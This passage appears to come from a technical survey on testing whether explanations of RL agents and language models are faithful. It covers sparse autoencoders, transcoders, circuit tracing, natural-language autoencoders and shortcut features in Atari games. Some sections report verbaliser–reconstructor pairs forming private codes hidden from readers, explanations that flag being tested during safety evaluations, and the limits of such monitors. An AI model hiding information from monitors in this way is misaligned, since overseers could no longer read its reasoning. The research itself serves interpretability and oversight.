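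The arbitrary layer should also carry the same kind of value as the concepts. Eight yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 256 states, while eight decimal numbers can distinguish far more, so a fair control for binary concepts has to be binary too. If the concepts have fixed meanings and can't adapt to the task, random selections from the same bank are a better comparison. Raman and colleagues included such selections among their baselines. With a quarter of the bank and perfect concept values, their chosen concepts earned 159% more reward than the best baseline in CartPole and 28% more in MiniGrid, but did poorly in Pong. In CartPole and MiniGrid, at least, the choice of concepts mattered, not just the number.

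With an existing policy, the tester can keep the encoder frozen and calculate the completeness score twice, once with the named concept directions and once with the same number of random directions. If the named concepts score 0.8 and random directions average 0.78, almost any directions would have scored about as well. If random directions average 0.3, the named ones capture much more of the information that the frozen layers can turn into correct actions.

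## Running a network on its explained internal features

Researchers who study language models run a test much like the completeness score, but on thousands or millions of features. They keep the original weights, replace some of the internal activations with the part the explanation accounts for, and run the rest of the network on the result. Because the rest of the network is frozen, it can't learn a new strategy to make up for missing information, as a retrained agent or a concept bottleneck trained from the start could.

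A language model is a policy that takes in a text and selects the next token, a word or part of a word. It processes the text in layers. In each one, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each position.

### Sparse autoencoders and loss recovered

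A single number in the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the network spreads each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It turns an activation $h$ into a long list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then turns the features back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

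TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Other versions penalise active features instead. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so people or other models must interpret each feature afterwards, usually from the texts that activate it most.

To test the features, researchers run the network up to the chosen layer, replace $h$ with $\hat h$, and let the remaining layers finish. They then measure the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A common summary is

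$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when the activation is wiped out, for example by setting it to zero. This is 1 minus the scaled performance gap, with the ablated network in place of the random policy.

The result depends heavily on how much the ablation raises the loss. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats and the loss with the autoencoder is 3.3. The table gives invented ablated losses for three baselines.

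| Baseline | Ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Network reduced to guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 96% |
| Activation replaced with its average | 5.0 | 85% |
| Only one MLP's output set to zero | 3.4 | 25% |

The autoencoder raises the loss by 0.3 nats in all three rows, which means that the network gives the right token about 26% less probability on (geometric) average. Removing the whole residual stream leaves almost nothing of the network, so nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

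Another way to express the loss is as the amount of training that would produce an equally bad model. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) made this comparison using Pythia 160M, a small language model with saved checkpoints from different stages of its training. With one sparse autoencoder in the residual stream, the model did about as well as a checkpoint that had seen only 10% of the training data, and so had used roughly 10% of the training compute.

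This measure can make the damage look larger than the first row of the table does. Loss usually falls steeply early in training and slowly later, so a small rise from the final loss can correspond to a large share of the training. The measure is also imprecise here because the checkpoints' losses on Paulo and Belrose's prompts did not fall steadily. The plain increase in nats is the easiest figure to interpret, and a tester should report it alongside either of the others.

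### Replacing the computation as well

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through sparse features, so it can take the MLP's place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as faithful as sparse autoencoders. In Pythia 160M, replacing one MLP with a transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data.

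Paulo and Belrose's transcoder also had a direct linear connection from input to output that bypassed the features. They added it because it improved the approximation without making the features harder to interpret. However, the 25% figure is the result for the features and this connection together, so it doesn't measure how sufficient the features are on their own.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced every MLP in a language model at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature values in layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output in layer $\ell$ is

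$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The resulting network, called a replacement model, keeps the original attention layers. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases.

That figure measures action agreement rather than loss, so it is better evidence of faithfulness. But Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting ones. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Because the original was right on every token tested, the test also can't show whether the replacement model would reproduce the original's mistakes.

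Small errors in each layer are enough to produce a score this low. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, and if each replacement independently preserved the right answer 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it only half the time. Errors in the replacement model's earlier layers also distort the inputs to later features, which were trained only on undistorted activations.

### Error terms

Because the full replacement model differs from the original so often, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a *local* replacement model, which they build separately for each text. It keeps the attention patterns and certain scaling factors that the original computed for that text. At each layer, it also adds the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, which preserves the original MLP outputs (Goodfire, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*).

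The local model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly, however poor the features are, because the error term adds back whatever the features miss. If one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the features predict 4.2, the error term is 0.8, which brings the total to 5.0. With no features at all, the error term would be 5.0 and the total would be the same.

This also affects Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness, which counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer closely match the model's. On the text it was built for, a local replacement model meets that standard perfectly, even if the match comes entirely from its error terms. A tester therefore has to treat error terms as unexplained.

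Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the output the features account for by graphing the influences that lead to it. The nodes include features, input tokens and error terms. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show what caused them. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes other than errors. The stricter replacement score counts whole paths from the input tokens to the output. On one example text, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

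Sometimes error nodes outnumber the features. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Keeping the attention patterns fixed hides other causes. The same model answered "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't explain how the model had picked that option, because the choice depended on which tokens it attended to. Neither score would reveal this gap, since attention patterns aren't nodes in the graph.

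Good replacement scores also don't guarantee that the features interact as the original model's parts do. On a text that pairs capitals with countries, the graph from ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. This made the graph simpler but hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other along the chain. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer transcoder describes it less faithfully, despite its better replacement score.

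Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features and observing the effects in the original network. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same changes in the local model and the original network, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

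An experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrates this kind of check. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates a "Texas" feature and answers "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the features belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the original model. A transcoder that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that do not appear. They conclude that the check reduces the dependence on the transcoder without removing it.

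### Keeping only the description of a feature

In all these tests, the network receives the exact numerical values of the features, while a person reading the explanation gets only a short description, such as "male pronouns". Paulo and Belrose tested whether the descriptions are enough by removing the part of the transcoder that computes the feature values.

1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, on the MLP in Pythia 160M's sixth layer.
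2. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from texts that activated it.
3. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, read each description together with a new text and predicted, from 0 to 10, how active the feature would be on the last token.
4. They rescaled the predictions so that each feature's values had the same distribution as its true values, and kept the 32 largest.
5. The transcoder's decoder turned these values into an MLP output, and the rest of Pythia ran as usual.

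They needed a separate prediction for every feature in every text, or 327 million predictions for 10,000 texts.

When a simulator predicted every feature's activation from its description, Pythia's loss was about that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero gave a similar loss, so the descriptions recovered close to 0% of the loss relative to that baseline. A simulator that ignored the descriptions and predicted that every feature was inactive would have done almost as well.

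Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the features and left the rest at their true values. The result was no better than setting part of the transcoder to zero, even when they chose the features with the best-scoring descriptions, and it was worse when they chose features at random. The descriptions beat zeroing only in a variant that rescaled using the empirical distribution of the activations.

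The rescaling helps the simulation by supplying information that isn't in the description, namely how often and how strongly each feature is active. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

False positives cause most of the problem. If the simulator wrongly marks just 1% of the inactive features as active, it adds about 327 false features to the 32 real ones. In practice, it correctly identified only about 80% of inactive features, which would mean about 6,500 false ones. Rescaling sets most of these back to zero, but it also removes many correct ones.

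Paulo and Belrose conclude that the descriptions aren't specific enough. Ameisen and colleagues say that people's interpretations of features are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when those features are active. But the result is for one small model, and it depends on the simulator as well as the descriptions, just as a distilled tree's performance depends on the tree as well as its features. A tester could separate the two effects by giving the same descriptions to a stronger simulator, and more detailed descriptions to the original one.

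### Natural-language autoencoders

Instead of describing features one at a time, a method from May 2026 describes a whole activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of the language model they want to explain. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to regenerate the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they report as the fraction of variance explained:

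$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

$\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructed activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

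The score also doesn't measure whether the network would still work if it ran on the reconstruction. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 9 and 1, and the next layer selects an action by the sign of the second. A text that conveys the first number exactly and omits the second has an FVE of 0.9, but the reconstruction contains no information about which action the network would have taken.

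Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried changing the network's behaviour by editing the text explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the original activation. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

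Adding a difference keeps the original activation, including everything the text failed to describe, as an error term would. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text is closer to the rebuilding test. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but on Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Together, these results are good evidence that the text can capture something the network uses, at least at the right layer, but they concern a single rhyme.

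### False claims in a good reconstruction

The explanations often contain false details. One explanation of a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, included a historical source that the text never mentioned. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

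Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor catches false claims, which shouldn't help it regenerate the activation. They deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the results varied so much that they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, argued that the reconstruction score is the wrong test for such claims. The reconstructor has no reason to prefer a true claim to a false one if both lead to the same activation. To measure how much a claim $c$ matters, Dingeto changes it to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the explanation alone, and records how far the score falls:

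$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the similarity between the reconstruction and the true activation, scaled so that a mismatched activation scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold.

The explanations from a publicly released autoencoder that explains Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on average. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Dingeto then altered the explanations as a whole to see what the score depended on.

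| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Words such as "the" and "of" hidden | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words hidden | 0.04 |

The score evidently depends on the general meaning of the text and hardly at all on its details. Many of the details may not be in the activation. Probes (simple classifiers trained on the activation) were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist.

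The 2% is a lower bound. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, Dingeto's method detected the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed claims at the same rate, the real share would be about 7%. The audit could also miss claims that overlap, because changing one mention of a rabbit may have little effect if other parts of the explanation suggest rabbits. A claim can be true even if it is ungrounded.

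Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on made-up stories, where the content of every activation was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation got her name right but put her at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the name lowered it by 0.01. Training had produced a private code between the verbaliser and reconstructor, in which false words carried real information. The code appeared in all five standard training runs. A reconstructor trained separately from the pair depended on the coded words far less.

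### A proposed fix and a defence

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims, but the verbaliser learned to restructure its sentences without making more of its claims grounded. Training the model being explained with a method called RECAP did work. RECAP adds small linear predictors during training that push the model to keep chosen information easy to read from its activations. In the story models, new explanations then described that information correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

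The improvement was smaller in Pythia 160M. With RECAP, 44% of the words that the explanations claimed were in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without it. A separate probe was more reliable, ranking a true claim about the chosen words above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

RECAP changes the policy, so it is more useful for future models than for testing an explanation of an existing policy. It covers only information the developer chose in advance, and most of its benefit vanished within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. Dingeto also notes that RECAP shows what an activation stores, not what the model uses. Altering the activations that stored the chosen information barely affected the model's behaviour.

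Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had accepted part of the objection in May. They advise people to read explanations for themes, to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and to confirm important findings by other methods. One such finding concerned an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English requests in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the requests had been translated into English but the answers had not. They also found that paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French lowered its reconstruction score only slightly, which is evidence against a private code in their autoencoders.

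This is a reasonable defence of the method as a source of hypotheses. The evidence for the hypothesis about Russian is the faulty data, which would be just as strong if the reconstruction score had been low. But people also want to use the explanations where no such check exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, for example, that explanations mention being tested more often during safety tests than in normal use. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that something in the activation differs between the two settings. The difference might be a belief about being tested, or a response to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting.

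### Training on false descriptions

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B that tested whether reconstruction forces explanations to be true. If it did, a verbaliser that started out writing false statements would end up writing true ones. Claude wrote the initial descriptions as usual for one autoencoder, and for another it was told to make every statement false.

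| Initial descriptions | FVE after training | Plausible claims before reconstruction training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstruct almost equally well, but one yields about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training for better reconstruction even made the normal explanations less plausible.

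In the false descriptions, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented everything else. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the ending reached an FVE of 0.67, so much of the score may come from that one accurate detail. Training did remove statements that were useless for reconstruction. When every initial description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser soon stopped including the demand.

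### Identifying an activation without describing it

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose a verbaliser calls every dog a cat and every cat a dog, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before regenerating the activation. The score stays the same, but the reader is now wrong about the animal. The proof covers any consistent relabelling of the explanations.

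Šekrst and Geld likewise argue that a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a serial number identifies a machine, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does.

To measure what readers learn from the explanations, Denamganaï used a text generator to write a true account of each of about 95 conversations, plus false versions that changed one or two claims. Several monitors, including a language model acting as a judge, then used the explanation to try to rank the true account above the false ones. Scores run from 0, the result when evidence is shuffled between conversations, to 100%, a perfect ranking.

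With Qwen2.5-7B, monitors scored 58% to 74% at matching accounts to conversations. The judge scored 12% at telling the true account from the false versions, and about 25% with Gemma-3-12B. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself, so the accounts were different enough to tell apart. Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor showed signs of a private code, but for Qwen, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser did as well as the one that had. Both autoencoders failed, so private codes don't explain the low scores.

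Facts about a conversation are easier to check, since anyone can look them up. Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's own processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

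## When a rebuilt policy matches the original for different reasons

A rebuilding test produces a fact about the rebuilt policy, for example that it earns 98% of the original's return. The tester usually wants to conclude something about the original, namely that it uses the explained features. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The rebuilt policy received only the explained features.
2. It earned about as much as the original.
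3. Policies that earn about the same choose the same actions.
4. Policies that choose the same actions on average also do so in rare states.
5. Policies that choose the same actions in every state they visit use the same features.
6. Therefore, the original uses the explained features.

Leakage and memory can give the rebuilt policy information beyond the explained features, but a careful tester can guard against both. The general claims about pairs of policies are a bigger problem because they can be false even when the experiment is flawless.

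Two policies can earn equal returns while acting differently, because many tasks have several good policies. In the walled grid, going north first earned as much as going east first. Measuring how often the policies choose the same action would expose the difference, but this average can hide disagreements in rare states.

### The light and the brake

Suppose a delivery robot sees the traffic light and the brake lights of the car ahead at 10,000 crossings, and these two cues agree at 9,900 of them. The robot stops exactly when the car ahead brakes, but the explanation is that it stops for red lights. A tester rebuilds the policy with access to only the traffic light, and the new policy learns to stop at red.

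| Light | Car ahead | Crossings | Original | Rebuilt policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Brakes | 4,950 | Stops | Stops |
| Green | Drives on | 4,950 | Drives on | Drives on |
| Green | Brakes | 50 | Stops | Drives on |
| Red | Drives on | 50 | Drives on | Stops |

The policies agree at 99% of the crossings overall, but at none of the 100 crossings where the cues differ. If $q$ is the share of crossings where the cues agree, then

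$$\text{agreement} = q \times 1 + (1 - q) \times 0 = q.$$

The 99% therefore measures how often the two cues agree in the test data. If the original did follow the light, the figure would be 100%, so only one percentage point separates a correct explanation from a wrong one. Ordinary imitation errors are often larger than that.

The original and rebuilt policies can earn the same return while making different mistakes. For example, if the original drives through 50 red lights, the rebuilt policy drives into 50 braking cars, and both mistakes carry the same penalty, the performance gap is 0.

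A small sample can also miss the problem. In 100 crossings drawn at random, the chance that the cues agree every time is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The tester needs about 300 crossings for a 95% chance of including at least one where the cues differ.

The original policy's record is more informative. The light was red at 5,000 crossings, and the robot stopped at 4,950 of them and drove on at 50. Since it acted differently in states with the same light, the light alone can't determine what it does. The tester can learn this without rebuilding the policy.

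If the car ahead always obeyed the light, the record would contain no such cases. The tester would then have to create them, by showing the original a red light and a car that drives on. De Haan and colleagues describe this in the notation of causal inference, where $do(x)$ means that someone sets $x$ instead of waiting for it to occur. For the robot,

$$p(\text{stop} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{4{,}950}{5{,}000} = 99\%, \qquad p(\text{stop} \mid do(\text{red})) = \frac{5{,}000}{10{,}000} = 50\%.$$

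If the tester sets the light to red at every crossing, the robot still stops only at the 5,000 crossings where the car ahead brakes, which is 50% of them. It also stops at 50% when the tester sets the light to green, so the light has no effect. Switching the brake lights from off to on at every crossing raises the robot's stopping rate from 0% to 100%. The tester must change only what the robot sees, because turning a real traffic light red would make the car ahead brake too.

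De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can predict an expert's actions after such changes only if it has learned which observations cause those actions, not just which ones correlate with them.

### Identical behaviour, different features

Two policies that take the same action in every state they visit may still use different features. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy the same expert, a taxi policy that completes five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers used COOL-MC to compute every state each network can reach and the action it takes there. The results were identical for 82 of the networks.

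They then ranked the taxi's ten features by gradient for each of these 82 networks. Only 21 networks shared a ranking with another one, so each of the other 61 had its own. But gradient rankings are weak evidence of what a network uses. The top feature in every ranking they list is a flag named "done", which presumably doesn't change until the taxi has finished.

Stronger evidence came from giving the taxi more jobs than it had in training. The table shows the chance that each of five networks completes all the jobs.

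| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

On five jobs, any of these networks would look like a perfect copy of any other. Gross and colleagues conclude that different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, which leaves open which one to trust.

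A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that finding one circuit that reproduces the behaviour doesn't rule out others that would too.

### The Pong shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues found redundancy in Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay. In recorded play, the heights of that paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball. This may even be more reliable, because the ball flickers on the screen.

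Importance maps did not reveal the shortcut. For agents that learned from pixels, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would watch. Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem only when they read the decision tree of a SCoBot, an agent that acts on a list of objects instead of pixels. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

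They then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. But the unfamiliar screen alone could hurt a frozen network, so they also tried a version in which the paddle stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball.

In this version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), a program holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. It does this by overwriting the paddle's height in the console's memory with its previous value. The screen looks normal and the opponent moves less than before, but its paddle no longer shows where the ball is. Agents do worse in this version too, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation.

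To correct the SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with colours and a few other features they considered unimportant, and trained new agents from reward. The new agents averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that could see the opponent, and they also played well when the opponent's paddle was invisible. They had learned to win with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. Delfosse and colleagues did not retrain the pixel agents this way.

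Now imagine a tester who sees only the scores from the ordinary game. The explanation under test claims that the old SCoBot watches the ball and its own paddle. Random play scores −20.7, so the scaled gap is

$$\frac{17.2 - 17.5}{17.2 - (-20.7)} \approx -0.008.$$

The explanation passes the test even though it omits the opponent, which the old agent needs to play better than chance. The rebuilt policy's scores are good evidence that the task doesn't require watching the opponent, but the tester would be wrong to infer that the old agent didn't watch it.

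Testing the list from the importance maps would have been no more useful. The ball and the two paddles are everything that moves in Pong, so a policy rebuilt on all three was bound to do well. The list was correct in that the agents did respond to the opponent's paddle, but it didn't show what they used the paddle for.

### Agents that fail at easier games

The problem also occurs in games other than Pong. Blüml and colleagues collected more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of which make the game simpler. An agent that does worse in a simpler version probably relied on something other than what the game requires, since added difficulty can't explain the drop. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still.

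To check that the variations are easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one game, then played the original and a variation. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores mostly fell. Even IMPALA, the pixel-based agent that handled the variations best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30% on nine games.

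An easier game can still look unfamiliar, so a drop in score alone doesn't identify the shortcut. Variations that break a single correlation, like the one with the lazy Pong opponent, give much clearer evidence. They would also improve a rebuilding test. If the original and rebuilt policies are run in the same variation and only one fails, the two must have relied on different things.

Robot policies have similar problems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, as well as models that hardly react when someone rewords the instruction. If each scene in the test data has only one instruction, a policy rebuilt on the instruction alone could choose the right task every time, even if the original never used the instruction.

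### Testing importance maps by changing the game

Researchers often treat an importance map as an explanation without testing it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that cited such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental support.

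Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own by changing the game's internal state. Most importance maps come from altering pixels, for example by blurring part of the screen, which produces images the game could never show. Changing the state and letting the game draw the screen avoids this problem. It can still go wrong if the change also affects something else that matters, as when moving the player changes its distance from every enemy.

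One claim concerned Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. According to a popular account, agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the maps do highlight the tunnel. If that account is right, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall, the highlight weakened on the left and strengthened on the right, so it depends on location. The agent may still aim at tunnels, because they measured only the map and not where the ball went.

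Their experiment on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, is more relevant to rebuilding. The map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own character. They changed the displayed score in four ways, by resetting it to 0 from time to time, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, but the highlights stayed much the same. Changes in reward and changes in highlighting were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27).

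The Amidar agent evidently reacted to the displayed score. The game is deterministic, so the agent may have learned to use the score to look up its next move. A player doesn't need the score to play well, so an agent retrained without it would probably do fine. An explanation that omitted the score would then pass the retraining test and still be wrong about the original agent. Changing the score that the original agent sees reveals the mistake.

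These experiments used one type of agent and two games, but later work has adopted their main recommendation. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up a map's values for each object and track the totals during training. They combine this with tests of behaviour, because the totals alone can't show whether a policy uses the objects it appears to attend to. In simulations of a human body with sight and a sense of its own posture, they found agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses.

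Attribution scores can also mislead inside language models. *reward-lens* (2026) examines reward models, which score other models' answers. For each of 64 components, it compares an attribution score with the effect of disrupting that component. In one model, the rankings by attribution and by effect had an average correlation of −0.26. Some components in the last layers had the highest attributions but almost no effect when disrupted, while some in the first layers had the largest effects. Each comparison used a single pair of answers, so the exact correlation is uncertain. Disrupting an early layer also disturbs every later layer, so a large effect shows that the network needs the component but doesn't show what the component contributes.

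Interventions show what a policy responds to, but researchers still have no independent record of how a trained network works. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that when a readable student model imitates a deep agent, its fidelity measures only agreement with a black box. They rebuilt the Atari console as software that gradient-based explanation methods can analyse. Their version exactly reproduces the screen and memory of all 64 games they tried.

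This lets researchers check explanation methods on a complex system whose workings they fully know. So far, Maier and colleagues have only shown that such checks are feasible. The known mechanism is also that of the console rather than a trained agent, so a method that explains the console correctly might still fail on an agent.

### Simplified models on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data also matches it on new data. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing lists of numbers that encode how deeply each bracket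 is nested.

The researchers simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. They froze the rest of the network and checked whether its predictions changed. With just four directions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

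The original and rebuilt versions also differed on more deeply nested strings. The original closed about 75% of brackets correctly in strings nested more deeply than any in its training data. A version rebuilt from eight directions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the main directions capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. Those facts are enough for strings like the ones in training, but the original also relies on finer distinctions to handle new ones.

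Another simplification made the layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better than it on deeper nesting. Matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar data therefore doesn't guarantee matching it on another.

Friedman and colleagues found similar differences in larger models trained on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting.

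Because the network was frozen, a weak student or failed training can't explain these results. But the models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. A rebuilding test that replaces many parts at once might show larger differences.

*Position* (2026), a paper on studying models during training, argues that an explanation should predict what a model does when a change in the data preserves the proposed mechanism but breaks competing shortcuts. It also calls for comparison with random baselines. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tests this kind of prediction on hundreds of small models trained on bracket and question-formation tasks. It argues that a prediction can be useful even if the explanation behind it scores poorly on standard measures of faithfulness.

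Those measures can be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes cases in which a common faithfulness score is higher for the circuit that behaves worse on held-out data. Researchers who use the score to choose between circuits may discard the better one.

### Why a large gap may not refute an explanation

A rebuilt policy can fail even when the explanation is correct. Q-learning can fail if the explained features merge states with different values, and a small decision tree may not be able to express the original's rule.

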